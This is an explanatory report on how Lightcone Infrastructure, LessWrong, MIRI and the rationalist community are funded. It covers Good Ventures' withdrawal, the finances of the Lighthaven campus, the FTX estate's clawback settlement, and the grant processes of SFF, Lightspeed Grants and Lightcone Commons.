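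Moskovitz also wanted the two communities to be less entangled. He thought the rationality community would be "more coherent and robust" with funders who shared its norms, and would not need to be tied to everything else Open Philanthropy and EA did. He disliked being the only large donor. When FTX began giving money away, he hoped many others would follow, but he stopped believing this after FTX collapsed. He said he did not have a controlling vote on Open Philanthropy's board, and that his power over the organization came from its lack of other donors. He offered to leave the board, but this would have changed little for Lightcone, since it would not have restored his funding.

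### After the withdrawal

In a longer account on a podcast in 2025, Habryka said that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had put Open Philanthropy in a "straight jacket". In Habryka's view, projects now had to be obviously low-risk, not just low-risk, because the staff spoke to the donors too rarely to argue for exceptions.

The hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and said that neither they nor Habryka was happy about it. Open Philanthropy had declined to send anyone but supplied a written reply, which the hosts read at the end. A listener objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly called the reputation story an oversimplification. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had corrected details while confirming the broad picture. The forum comments support Habryka's account of how blunt the policy was, but not the idea that Moskovitz's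 motives were only about reputation.

On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider some kinds of work.

| Area | Good Ventures' position after October 1, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Digital minds | Open to recommendations |
| Right-of-center AI policy | Will consider a wider range, case by case |
| Macrostrategy (research on humanity's long-term prospects) and futurism | Will consider some work, case by case |
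| Wild animals and invertebrates | Not mentioned |
| Rationality community | Not mentioned |

The update named macrostrategy and futurism only as examples of "a couple other smaller areas", so it did not strictly rule out the rationality community. But two months later Habryka wrote that the grantmaker, by then called Coefficient Giving, still appeared to have "some kind of blacklist" covering Lightcone. He expected this to last at least through 2026 but planned to apply to any program that would consider Lightcone.

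Nothing public suggests that he was wrong. Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI in early 2026 shows that he is willing to fund a rationalist organization he chooses, but neither he nor Coefficient Giving has announced a grant to Lightcone or a new policy toward it. Unlike Lightcone, MIRI doesn't run a public forum or rent out a conference venue, so funding it makes him answerable for fewer people's speech.

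Lightcone could in principle get money from another donor through Coefficient Giving. In the October update, Open Philanthropy asked to hear about promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures, because it now worked with more donors. In 2024, Habryka had doubted that this would help. He thought the staff would keep protecting Moskovitz's reputation when they advised other donors, and that a new donor with more than about $200 million to give should hire some of them away and start a separate organization.

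## Lighthaven: how far a conference campus can pay for Lightcone

Good Ventures won't pay for Lightcone's work, but Lightcone owns a Berkeley campus, Lighthaven, that brings in revenue. In 2025 Lighthaven took in about $3.2 million, slightly more than the $3.1 million Lightcone received in donations. The campus cost $3.6 million, however, so for now LessWrong's donors are subsidizing the conference business.

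### Buying and renovating the hotel

Lighthaven used to be the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel with several buildings. Lightcone completed the purchase on about November 4, 2022, a week before FTX filed for bankruptcy. It paid $16.5 million and spent about $6 million on a year-long renovation, according to Lightcone Infrastructure. (Habryka has also put the renovation figure at $7 million to $8 million, but that includes $1.2 million for a house next door.) Habryka designed the campus for conversations among two to six people, with many small nooks indoors and out, because people at ordinary conferences end up standing in crowded hallways. At conferences where Lightcone got a question about the venue onto the feedback form, guests rated the venue 9.4 out of 10 on average.

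Jaan Tallinn lent Lightcone $20 million, enough to cover the campus's full price and $3.5 million of repairs and renovation. Court papers name the lender as Slimrock Investments, a company registered in Singapore. Habryka confirmed in the comments on *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte Ltd and how are they related* that Tallinn owns Slimrock. Lightcone pays 5% interest, or $1 million a year, and doesn't have to repay any of the $20 million until the loan comes due.

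SFF and Open Philanthropy provided most of the other $3 million or so for the renovation. Lightcone Infrastructure says FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven. But FTX did encourage Lightcone to expand aggressively, and it put up a $1 million deposit during the purchase, which it expected to get back. Habryka thinks that, judging by how the purchase turned out, it would have made sense without FTX, but that nobody would have taken the risk at the time. If he is right, Lighthaven exists partly because of the boom in EA funding, even though a longtime supporter of MIRI lent most of the money.

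Accounts of who owns the campus conflict. According to a 2024 reply on the prediction market *Will Lighthaven shut down in 2024*, a company of Tallinn's held all the equity. But Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* described the owner as a subsidiary of CFAR, which was then Lightcone's parent, and by 2026 the owner was a subsidiary of Lightcone. The reply may have meant that Tallinn's loan was as large as the property's value, which would leave no equity for anyone else.

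That would also mean Lightcone can't sell the campus to pay for LessWrong. In late 2024 Habryka valued Lighthaven at about $20 million as an event venue, the same amount as the loan. He thought most buyers would turn it back into a hotel and might pay only $15 million, which would leave Lightcone $5 million short of what it owed.

### The FTX estate's lawsuit

On May 13, 2024, the managers of FTX's bankruptcy sued CFAR, Lightcone, the company that held the hotel, and FTX's own foundation. PacerMonitor's docket, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), classifies the case as an attempt to recover "fraudulent transfers". The term doesn't imply that Lightcone committed fraud, because American bankruptcy law often lets an estate take back money that a company gave away in the two years before it failed and distribute it to creditors.

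The FTX estate wanted about $4.9 million, according to Protos. This included a $2 million grant from March 2022, and FTX had approved another $1.5 million that October, less than six weeks before it went bankrupt. Habryka put the grants at around $4 million. The remaining $1 million was the hotel deposit, which he said Lightcone had never owned. FTX had sent it to a title company, a firm that holds money while a property changes hands. The title company was due to return the deposit just as FTX collapsed, but couldn't reach anyone there.

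The estate alleged "upon information and belief", a phrase for claims that a plaintiff can't yet prove, that much of the grant money had gone into the hotel. Habryka replied that most of the grants had paid for the Lightcone Offices, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and that Lightcone had spent almost all of the money before FTX failed. He also wrote that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023, after paying its renovation bills. So even if no FTX grant went directly to the hotel, the grants probably freed up other money for it.

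The estate also complained that CFAR had ignored its letters for months. Habryka admitted that Lightcone had left some unanswered. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and as far as he remembered, every one he interviewed had told him to wait. He now thinks this advice was a mistake. Before the suit, Lightcone offered the estate about $700,000, which Habryka called a large fraction of Lightcone's assets and cash. The estate turned it down without a counteroffer.

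In 2023 Habryka asked Lightcone's two biggest remaining funders for money to give back to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF gave barely enough to cover what Lightcone already owed others. Some effective altruists thought Lightcone should have repaid the money anyway. One pointed out to Habryka that the two Effective Ventures charities, which had housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, had paid FTX's estate as much as they received from FTX in 2022. Another argued that a charity that has spent a grant at least got some good out of it, while FTX's victims got nothing.

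Habryka said he would probably have returned the money if Lightcone had been able to. This is believable, since Lightcone was in debt until about the third quarter of 2023. But it was short of cash partly because it was renovating a hotel, so FTX was not the only reason it couldn't return the money.

### The settlement and the withheld grants

By the end of 2024 the two sides had settled for $1.7 million, or about 43% of the grants. Tallinn and SFF's parent organization provided the money. Legal fees at 15% of the grants would have cost Lightcone about another $600,000.

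Tallinn is recovering $1.29 million of this by withholding half of each grant that SFF recommends for Lightcone, and the other $410,000 was in effect a gift. Lightcone Infrastructure says that Tallinn decided the lower figure was fairer after complications in the settlement talks.

SFF has to recommend about $2.58 million before Lightcone can receive its grants in full again. Lightcone expected to come very close to that amount if its 2025–26 fundraiser earned SFF's full match, because Tallinn would have withheld as much as he paid, up to $325,000. Based on the fundraiser's total shown in June 2026, he would have withheld only about $160,000 to $180,000, so Lightcone may have to wait for another round of grants.

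Tallinn also receives money from Lightcone. In 2025 Lightcone owed his company two interest payments totaling $2 million, while SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone and he withheld part of that. Some of what readers gave to save LessWrong therefore went to Lightcone's most important donor as interest. But Lightcone would have no campus without his loan, and he has been a patient lender. In late 2024, when Lightcone was nearly out of money, he agreed to postpone that November's payment until March, which a bank might have refused to do. Lightcone now depends on Tallinn's goodwill for its campus as well as its grants.

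### The accounts for 2025

Habryka at first projected that Lighthaven would lose about $1 million a year, which donors would make up. Demand was higher than he expected, and in late 2024 he predicted that Lighthaven would break even in 2025.

| | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Running costs | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
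| Interest | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Surplus or loss | −$0.8 million | $0 | −$0.4 million |

In 2025, Lighthaven earned $600,000 more than Habryka had forecast, but its running costs were $1 million higher than forecast. He had expected them to stay the same because the campus had been wasting money and some 2024 expenses would not recur. In his budget, staff for cleaning, repairs, operations and sales made up nearly half the running costs. More guests mean more work for most of these staff, so it isn't surprising that costs rose with revenue.

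About $300,000 of the 2025 loss was property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption, which usually takes two to three years to process. If the exemption is granted, Lightcone would get back the tax it paid while waiting, which would reduce Lighthaven's 2025 loss to about $100,000.

The interest makes a bigger difference. Without it, Lighthaven would have had a surplus of $600,000 in 2025. Lightcone's other projects, including LessWrong, used about $1.7 million in donations, so the campus could have covered about a third of their cost. With the tax exemption as well, it could have covered just over half. If Tallinn forgave the loan, or another donor paid it off, Lightcone would need to raise roughly $1 million a year instead of $2 million. But this would cost the donor $20 million, and an endowment of that size earning 5% would also give Lightcone $1 million a year.

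With the loan in place, Lighthaven would have to earn $2.1 million a year more after costs than it did in 2025 for Lightcone to stop asking for donations, with $400,000 covering its own loss and $1.7 million covering everything else. Extra bookings alone probably can't produce this. Between 2024 and 2025, revenue grew by $1.4 million but the loss shrank by only $400,000, so each additional dollar of revenue left about 29 cents after costs. At that rate, Lighthaven would need over $7 million in new revenue, which would more than triple its sales. The campus had its busiest year in 2025, when one client used the space for five months.

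Even these accounts may understate Lighthaven's costs. In its late 2024 budget, Lightcone listed $1.4 million in pay for its six core staff separately from Lighthaven's costs, and Habryka guessed that about 65% of their work would go to LessWrong. Some of the rest probably went to Lighthaven. If Lightcone still keeps its accounts this way, a stand-alone venue would have to pay for some work that the core staff now do for the campus.

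### How Lighthaven sets its prices

Lightcone agreed on prices with many organizations it already knew by splitting the benefit of each booking equally. It asked the organizers for the highest price at which they would still choose Lighthaven over their next best option. It then estimated how much the event would add to its own costs and charged the amount halfway between the two. For example, if an event would cost Lightcone $20,000 and the organizer would pay up to $40,000, the price would be $30,000. Each side would be $10,000 better off than if the event had gone elsewhere.

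Lightcone Infrastructure says that organizers valued their bookings, on average, at about twice the added cost, as in this example. Lighthaven therefore keeps about a third of the price to pay for interest, property tax and other expenses that don't depend on the event. This is close to the 29 cents per dollar in its accounts. Even at a third, Lightcone would need $6.3 million in new bookings to do without donations.

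A reader of the 2024 appeal suggested charging regular customers nearly the most they would pay, since they would lose a venue they liked if Lightcone went bankrupt. If Lighthaven priced all its bookings by the 50–50 rule and every client then agreed to pay its maximum, revenue would rise by a third, or about $1.1 million. The campus would cover its interest and have about $700,000 left for LessWrong and the other projects. This is an upper limit on the gain from higher prices, because Lightcone used the rule only with organizations it already knew. Clients who expected to pay their maximum would also have a strong reason to understate it.

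Lightcone sees the discount as part of its charitable work. Since clients value the campus at about 1.33 times what they pay, it calculates that the $3.1 million in event revenue it then expected for 2025 was worth about $4.1 million to them. Lighthaven cost less than that, so Lightcone argues that anyone who thinks its clients deserve donations should think the same of the campus. The argument has a sound basis, because the clients had to back their estimates with higher prices, and many raised them after their events. But it doesn't help a donor who cares mainly about LessWrong, for whom the discount is money Lightcone could have spent on keeping the website running.

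Lightcone's own events make little difference to its finances. LessOnline, its yearly festival for bloggers, drew over 600 people in 2025 and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000. Inkhaven, a month-long residency where 41 writers each published a post every day, cost about $50,000 on balance, mostly because Lightcone could have rented the campus to someone else that November. Inkhaven helped the LessWrong website more than the business, since its residents wrote nearly 30% of the site's posts that month and 11 of the 20 most popular.

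### The clients and their funders

Lighthaven's largest known customer in 2025 was MATS, which trains people to do AI safety research. MATS paid about $1.2 million, or 37% of the campus's revenue, for a total of five months. The total share from AI safety groups must be higher, since others also hold events there, but Lightcone's published totals don't separate them from clients such as the prediction market festival Manifest.

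MATS has received grants from Open Philanthropy, so some of Good Ventures' money probably still reached Lightcone as rent from MATS, even though Good Ventures would no longer fund Lightcone directly. Lighthaven's revenue makes Lightcone less dependent on grants, but Lightcone still depends on EA funders more than its accounts show. If those funders cut back on AI safety, Lightcone's customers would have less to spend on conferences.

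This money is more secure than a grant in one respect. A client such as MATS chooses Lighthaven because it needs rooms, so Lightcone doesn't have to persuade the client's funders that LessWrong is a good influence on the world. But MATS has arranged to move its summer program to a space of its own, and Lightcone expected this to disrupt its bookings for 2026. Habryka expects the departure to raise revenue in the long run, because MATS paid less per day than almost any other customer, but Lightcone first has to fill the empty months. If it lost all $1.2 million and saved two-thirds of that in costs, its yearly loss would double to about $800,000.

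In December 2025 Lightcone expected Lighthaven to earn $100,000 to $200,000 more in 2026 than in 2025, despite losing MATS. By the middle of 2026 it projected revenue of $3.5 million for the year, though it still had few bookings for the fall. If Lighthaven earns that much without spending more than in 2025, its loss will fall to about $100,000, and a property tax exemption would turn that into a small profit. Lightcone could then keep the campus without using donations, but LessWrong would still need almost as much from donors as before.

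### Whom the campus should host

Lightcone's choice of customers for Lighthaven has also caused a dispute. Mikhail Samin, who thinks LessWrong could run on much less money, objected to Lightcone's hosting an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He argues that Lightcone lets people use its resources in ways the community wouldn't endorse, and says he knows donors who now regret giving. Many of these donors gave to reduce the danger from companies like OpenAI.

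Lightcone included Samin's criticism in its 2025 fundraising post, alongside recommendations from its supporters. It also explained there that outside organizations run almost all the events at Lighthaven, while Lightcone provides the venue and some help with operations. On this view, Lightcone does not endorse everyone who speaks at Lighthaven by renting it out. Habryka had made a similar case for LessWrong in 2024, when he told Moskovitz that people who run forums have to let in some people they find despicable. Lightcone also describes its attitude to the leading AI companies as relatively adversarial.

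Lightcone's position is weaker than an ordinary hotel's would be, because it gives organizations it knows half the benefit of each booking and asks donors to cover Lighthaven's losses on the grounds that the campus's events help humanity. If Lightcone credits the campus with the good conversations that happen there, it also has to accept some responsibility for the harmful ones.

If the organizers of an event with Altman pay the full commercial rate, they help cover Lighthaven's costs and donors have to give less. If they get a discount, Lightcone's donors are in effect helping to pay for the event. Lightcone could answer much of the objection by charging full price for any event it wouldn't support with a donation, but it would still have to decide which events those are. The more Lightcone relies on rent, the more it will cost to turn such clients away.

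## Grantmaking run by rationalists: the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants

Jaan Tallinn, who lent Lightcone the money for its campus, is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to Lightcone and MIRI. SFF announced about $146 million in grants from 2019 to 2025. Habryka helped design SFF's process for choosing grants and later started two grant programs at Lightcone that work much the same way. If these programs are separate from effective altruism, the rationalist organizations have a large source of money that EA doesn't control.

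### How SFF began

SFF grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the nonprofit that gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked at MIRI, co-founded BERI in 2017, and Tallinn paid for much of its grantmaking. In 2019 BERI used about $2 million of his donations to start SFF, which gave away roughly that amount in its first round.

SFF recommends grants, but the donors pay for them and can refuse any recommendation. A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp manages the recommendation procedure, known as the S-Process. According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, Critch, Tallinn, Habryka, Kevin Arlin and Jason Moggridge developed it. Habryka heads Lightcone, which is now recommended for money through the process he helped design.

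Tallinn was the only donor in 2025, but others had contributed in some earlier years. Jed McCaleb joined him for a round in 2021, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), and the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, contributed in 2023.

### How the S-Process works

Applicants usually begin with a "speculation grant", an early payment from one of a group of people whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser trusts to make quick decisions. SFF later subtracts this payment from the grant it recommends. If it recommends less than the applicant has already received, the applicant keeps the full speculation grant.

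For each round, the donors agree on four to twelve evaluators, called recommenders. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good an extra dollar would do as the grant gets larger. The curve normally slopes downward. A project's first $50,000 might pay for an essential researcher, while its fifth $50,000 might pay for a nicer office.

Software then simulates spending the money. It goes through the recommenders in turn, each time giving a little of one recommender's budget to the applicant that person thinks would do the most good with it, given what the applicant has already received. The recommenders look at the results, vote on which applicants to discuss, argue about them and redraw their curves. The software keeps recalculating the grants until the last meeting ends.

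Tallinn also draws curves, which show how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. He can change the final amounts or make grants of his own. In late 2023 the recommenders settled on $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, but Tallinn had already given it $1 million (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

An applicant needs only one enthusiastic recommender. To see why, suppose Ruth and Omar have $300,000 to divide among a lab, a training course and a magazine. They score the value of each applicant's first, second and third $50,000.

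| Recommender | Lab | Course | Magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10, 7, 4 | 8, 5, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Omar | 7, 6, 5 | 5, 3, 1 | 9, 8, 3 |

The donor trusts them equally, so each directs $150,000. They take turns spending $50,000, and Ruth goes first.

1. Ruth gives to the lab, which she scores at 10.
2. Omar gives to the magazine, which he scores at 9.
3. Ruth gives to the course, because its first $50,000 scores 8 and the lab's second scores only 7.
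4. Omar gives to the magazine again, for a score of 8.
5. Ruth gives the lab its second $50,000, for a score of 7.
6. Omar scores more money for the magazine at only 3, so he gives the lab its third $50,000, for a score of 5.

The lab ends up with $150,000, the magazine with $100,000 and the course with $50,000. Ruth thinks the magazine is worthless, but it gets a third of the money. If both recommenders had to approve each grant, the magazine would get nothing. Even if the donor trusted Ruth twice as much as Omar and let her direct $200,000, Omar would still spend his $100,000 on the magazine.

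SFF's process is designed to fund projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. This suits unusual organizations such as MIRI and Lightcone, which many evaluators would not choose. But recommenders cannot block a colleague's bad idea. They can only ask SFF to publish their disagreement, as at least two did in 2025 over funding of $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio.

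In 2025 SFF also added an artificial recommender that used the average of everyone's curves. It accounted for only about a tenth of the money.

### Recusals and matching pledges

Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest at the start of a round. A recommender with a conflict may answer questions about the applicant but can't join the discussion or recommend a grant. Lightcone says this rule excludes about half of the recommenders from evaluating its application and substantially reduces its grants.

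The claim is plausible. In the example, recusing Ruth from the magazine's case would change nothing, but recusing Omar would leave it with no money. Friends of an organization are more likely than strangers to be the recommenders who, like Omar, would fund it. Lightcone therefore probably loses more from these recusals than it would if SFF excluded half of the recommenders at random.

The 2025 figures are consistent with this. That year SFF had six recommenders on its Main Track, three on a Freedom Track for preventing concentrated power, and three on a Fairness Track for using AI to help disadvantaged people. The Main Track recommenders included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run MIRI. The Freedom Track recommenders included Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist writer on the board of CFAR, Lightcone's former parent.

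| Applicant | Main Track | Freedom Track | Average of all recommenders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| Lightcone | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $40,000 | $1,311,000 |

Each organization got almost nothing from the track where its known associates sat. Recusals can't fully explain this for MIRI, because the four other Main Track recommenders apparently weren't very interested. Three people on the Freedom Track, or perhaps only one of them, were responsible for 97% of MIRI's recommendation. With different recommenders, MIRI might have received very little. An organization that relies on SFF therefore depends on that year's recommenders as well as on Tallinn.

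SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, partly to make the organizations it funds less dependent on it. Under a pledge, Tallinn pays only if other people give too. Applicants choose how much he adds to each outside dollar, from 25 cents to $4. The software favors applicants who accept a pledge, because their grants bring in other money. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, chose the lowest rate, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million elsewhere to collect its full $696,000.

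Pledges made up $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, or 28%. They also carry a risk for the applicant, as MIRI found when it nearly missed the deadline for its match. A pledge makes an organization more independent only if it attracts donors who would not have given otherwise, and some donors would surely have given anyway.

### Totals from 2019 to 2026

The table adds up the rounds in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, with the final figure for 2025.

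| Year | Total | Included in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2.0 million | One round |
| 2020 | $5.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | Two rounds |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | Two rounds |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | Two rounds, with $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | One round, and $4.1 million for safeguards built into AI chips |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | One round |

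SFF often spends more than it plans. It estimated that it would spend $10 million to $20 million in 2025, but its Freedom Track alone recommended $14 million after expecting at most $4 million. Tallinn evidently decided during the round to give much more.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 recipients by their work over the previous two years and estimated that $29.4 million, or 86% of the money, went to work on AI. Many recipients do several kinds of work, so the estimate is the midpoint of a range from $28.2 million to $30.6 million. About $2.6 million went to protection against biological threats. In earlier years, SFF spread its money more widely, over subjects such as nuclear war and general disaster preparation.

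The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million for 2026. Its main round, with $14 million to $28 million, kept the three tracks, and SFF scheduled the round's recommendations for September. It also planned separate rounds of $2 million to $4 million each for climate change, animal welfare and technologies that enhance human abilities, with results due by the end of November.

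SFF has struggled to keep up with demand. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described his fourth time as a recommender. More than 200 applications remained after the first screening, and SFF expects each recommender to spend about 30 hours on a round. That allows about nine minutes per application, without counting time for meetings. Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times the expected hours and still felt short of time. He thought the applicants were much better than before and AI tools had helped, but the process "was clearly breaking down".

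SFF is also much smaller than Coefficient Giving, whose expected giving for 2026 is more than fifty times SFF's 2025 total. SFF can replace much of the funding one organization loses when Good Ventures withdraws, but it could not do this for many organizations at once.

### Lightspeed Grants

In June 2023 Lightcone launched its own program, Lightspeed Grants, with Tallinn as the main donor. In *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, Habryka (2023) complained that grantmakers used long forms and could take months to reply. He also wanted to stop what he called "donor-chicken", in which each donor delays a grant, hoping another will pay first.

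Lightspeed's application form was supposed to take one or two hours to complete. Applicants could ask for between $5,000 and $5 million and expect an answer within 60 days, or within 14 days if they needed one urgently. Lightspeed roughly kept to the 60-day deadline, though at least one decision was a few days late. But in late July, more than 200 applicants who had allowed a quick decision learned that they would have to wait for the regular one.

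To deal with donor-chicken, the software first let each evaluator spend as if nobody else were giving, then refunded the overlap. If four evaluators each gave an organization $1,000, the organization kept $1,000 in total and each evaluator got back $750 to spend on their next choice. The software repeated this until almost nothing was left to refund. Evaluators therefore had little reason to wait for others to give first.

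Lightspeed had a budget of $5 million but recommended $9.62 million, in grants ranging from $1,000 to $493,000. Many went to individual researchers. SFF's announcement lists all of this money under Tallinn's name.

Lightspeed Grants did not run a second round. Habryka later said he had stopped in large part because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything Lightcone did except LessWrong. Lightcone had also not felt comfortable applying to Lightspeed for the cost of running it, because it worried that using a grant program to pay for itself could lead to corruption.

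### Habryka's charge against Open Philanthropy

During the argument over Good Ventures' withdrawal in June 2024, Habryka accused Open Philanthropy of helping to keep AI safety dependent on one donor. He said it had refused to fund his attempts to bring in other donors and had discouraged him from working on them, "most notably SFF and most recently Lightspeed Grants".

A commenter was surprised. Tallinn already wanted to give large sums, and Habryka was helping him do it, so it seemed natural for Tallinn to pay. If Open Philanthropy had added to the pool, it would have been giving out its own money by another route, and the field would have depended on it just as much.

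Habryka answered that he had asked only for staff and software costs, and that he had built Lightspeed to attract donors other than Tallinn. He agreed that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave the bill to Tallinn. He said the discouragement had hurt more, and that he had mostly picked it up in casual conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them. He said Open Philanthropy had kept him waiting for six months and then turned down all his projects except LessWrong, without asking how much they would cost.

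The grant records support part of Habryka's account. He dated his request to about April 2023, and Good Ventures lists the award to Lightcone, with its "exit grant" for other work, in October. But the records can't show what staff said in conversation, and Habryka was describing an impression formed over several years. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka, and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time. But Moskovitz had not been present for those conversations, so his response doesn't confirm them.

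The commenter was right about SFF, which grew to $40 million a year using other people's money. The objection is weaker for Lightspeed, because a program meant to recruit new donors needs funding before they arrive. Even so, Tallinn could have covered the running costs directly. Open Philanthropy's refusal probably delayed the search for new donors, but Habryka has not shown that Open Philanthropy intended to keep them away.

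### Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund

Habryka tried again in July 2026. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced a platform where any number of donors can share applications and evaluators, with a round every three months. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, which should spare them some of the strain Mowshowitz described at SFF. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and Lightcone Commons had decided its grants by November.

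Tallinn and Moskovitz were among the largest donors in the first round, although Moskovitz had said in 2024 that he no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community. His return is broadly consistent with what he wanted, because donors on the platform choose their own recipients or evaluators and take no responsibility for anyone else's choices. But donors normally pay Lightcone a 3% fee, so some of his money may now reach Lightcone as payment for a service.

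At the full rate, Lightcone's fees on a round of $15 million to $25 million would be $450,000 to $750,000. Four such rounds a year would bring in $1.8 million to $3 million, about as much as Lightcone now has to raise in donations. Lightcone will keep less than this, because it gives large donors a discount and has to pay for staff, legal checks and software. The total also depends on donors coming back every three months.

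Lightcone has taken in a grantmaker from effective altruism as well. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (2023), or ARM Fund, started that December to support technical research, policy work and training. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, set it up for donors who wanted to give only to AI safety. Caleb Parikh, one of its leaders, was also in charge of EA Funds, according to the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's list of staff. In 2025 it became a program of Lightcone. (Lightcone names its earlier legal home as Emergent Ventures, an unrelated grant program. This is probably a slip, since the donation page *AI Risk Mitigation Fund* names Effective Ventures, the former parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism.)

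In August 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it was closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers wrote that some of the grants they most wanted to make were legally complicated or could damage the reputation of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which now houses EA Funds. The manager had begun to avoid such grants, and called the Centre's caution reasonable but did not want to accept that tradeoff. The old managers would keep control of up to three-quarters of the remaining money, or about $2.8 million, and planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons. The rest would go to a new AI fund at the Centre.

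Effective altruists had donated much of this money, but a rationalist organization now runs the platform that distributes it. Habryka had helped manage the Long-Term Future Fund for years, so the institution changed more than the people making the decisions. Lightcone waived its fees on the transfer to avoid a conflict of interest. One reader replied that favoritism was the larger risk, because the field is so small that the managers would be giving money to friends and former colleagues.

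### Whether SFF is separate from effective altruism

Tallinn is an EA-linked funder only in the broad sense, because he funds EA organizations. The grants announced for late 2023 included $405,000 for three teams at the Centre for Effective Altruism, about $762,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, $12,000 for 80,000 Hours and $275,000 for Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that effective altruists used for conferences. Together these were about 7% of the round. Of these recipients, only the Centre received a grant in 2025, for $117,000, or 0.3% of the total.

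SFF's recommenders have closer ties to the rationalists than to EA's institutions. Of the nine who let SFF publish their names in 2025, two ran MIRI and a third, Mowshowitz, sat on CFAR's board. A fourth, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had directed a Cambridge research center that Tallinn co-founded. The three Fairness Track recommenders, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman, came from AI ethics and policy research, outside both movements, but their track directed only $1.8 million. Three other recommenders stayed anonymous, and some of them may work for EA organizations.

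SFF and Open Philanthropy have funded many of the same groups. At least eleven of SFF's 2025 grantees had also received money from Open Philanthropy: MIRI, Lightcone, MATS, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, Metaculus, RAND, Rethink Priorities and SecureBio. SFF recommended about $8 million for them, or 23% of its 2025 total. The true overlap is probably larger, since this count includes only well-known cases. Some groups relied on both funders from the start. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, received $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF in its first year, according to *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

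Sharing grantees doesn't make SFF dependent on Open Philanthropy, because two funders worried about the same danger will often choose the same experts. SFF's independence is easier to judge when the two disagree, as they did over Lightcone. Good Ventures ruled out grants to Lightcone in 2024, and SFF independently recommended $1.3 million for it the next year, though Tallinn withheld part of the money.

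Tallinn is best described as a rationalist donor who also supports effective altruism. He took up AI risk because of the Singularity Institute's arguments, before EA had a name, and he gives away his own fortune through evaluators he helps choose. His aims are close to MIRI's. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists speed limits for AI, data center certification and off-switches among his priorities. The label "EA-linked" is accurate in the broad sense, but it gives little information about who makes his decisions.

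Tallinn does share one financial risk with Moskovitz, because both invested early in Anthropic. If Tallinn's grants depend heavily on those shares, a collapse in the company's value could hurt SFF and EA's largest donor at the same time. The investment doesn't seem to have made him protective of the industry. On December 5, 2026, International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* reported that he was calling for a moratorium on developing frontier models, Anthropic's main business.

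## Measuring donor concentration at MIRI and Lightcone

Donor concentration measures how much of an organization's money comes from a few donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz have both given MIRI large sums, but a charity with no EA-linked money could still depend on one or two people. The largest donor supplied 61% of the money in the gifts MIRI announced for December 2025 to early 2026. Lightcone's largest donor in 2025 probably supplied between 21% and 35% of its donations. These figures come from the organizations' announcements, because the public tax returns don't name donors.

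### What a Form 990 shows

A Form 990 is the annual return that most American charities must file and make public. It lists a charity's income, spending, net assets (what it owns minus what it owes), directors and best-paid staff. ProPublica shows that MIRI paid Yudkowsky $599,970 in 2024, slightly more than it received in contributions that year. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) shows that it has chosen the spending-based rule on lobbying. It spent $56,933 of the $475,435 allowed in 2024.

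Outsiders can also learn from the return who controls a charity. According to Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings, Habryka was Lightcone's only voting director in 2024. In January 2025 he approved a board with two independent members, Matthew Gray and Daniel Kokotajlo.

Charities report their large donors on Schedule B, an attachment to the return, but the public copy leaves out the names. In Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, "RESTRICTED" replaces each donor's name, address and gift. On its *Transparency and Financials* page, MIRI voluntarily names or describes 12 donors who have each given at least $500,000, out of thousands of donors since 2000. The page doesn't list how much each gave in a particular year.

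### The public support test

Another attachment, Schedule A, gives some indirect evidence about large donors. A charity such as MIRI uses it to add up its gifts, investment income and certain other income over five years, then calculates 2% of the total. A donor's gifts count as public support up to that amount, and the rest is "excess".

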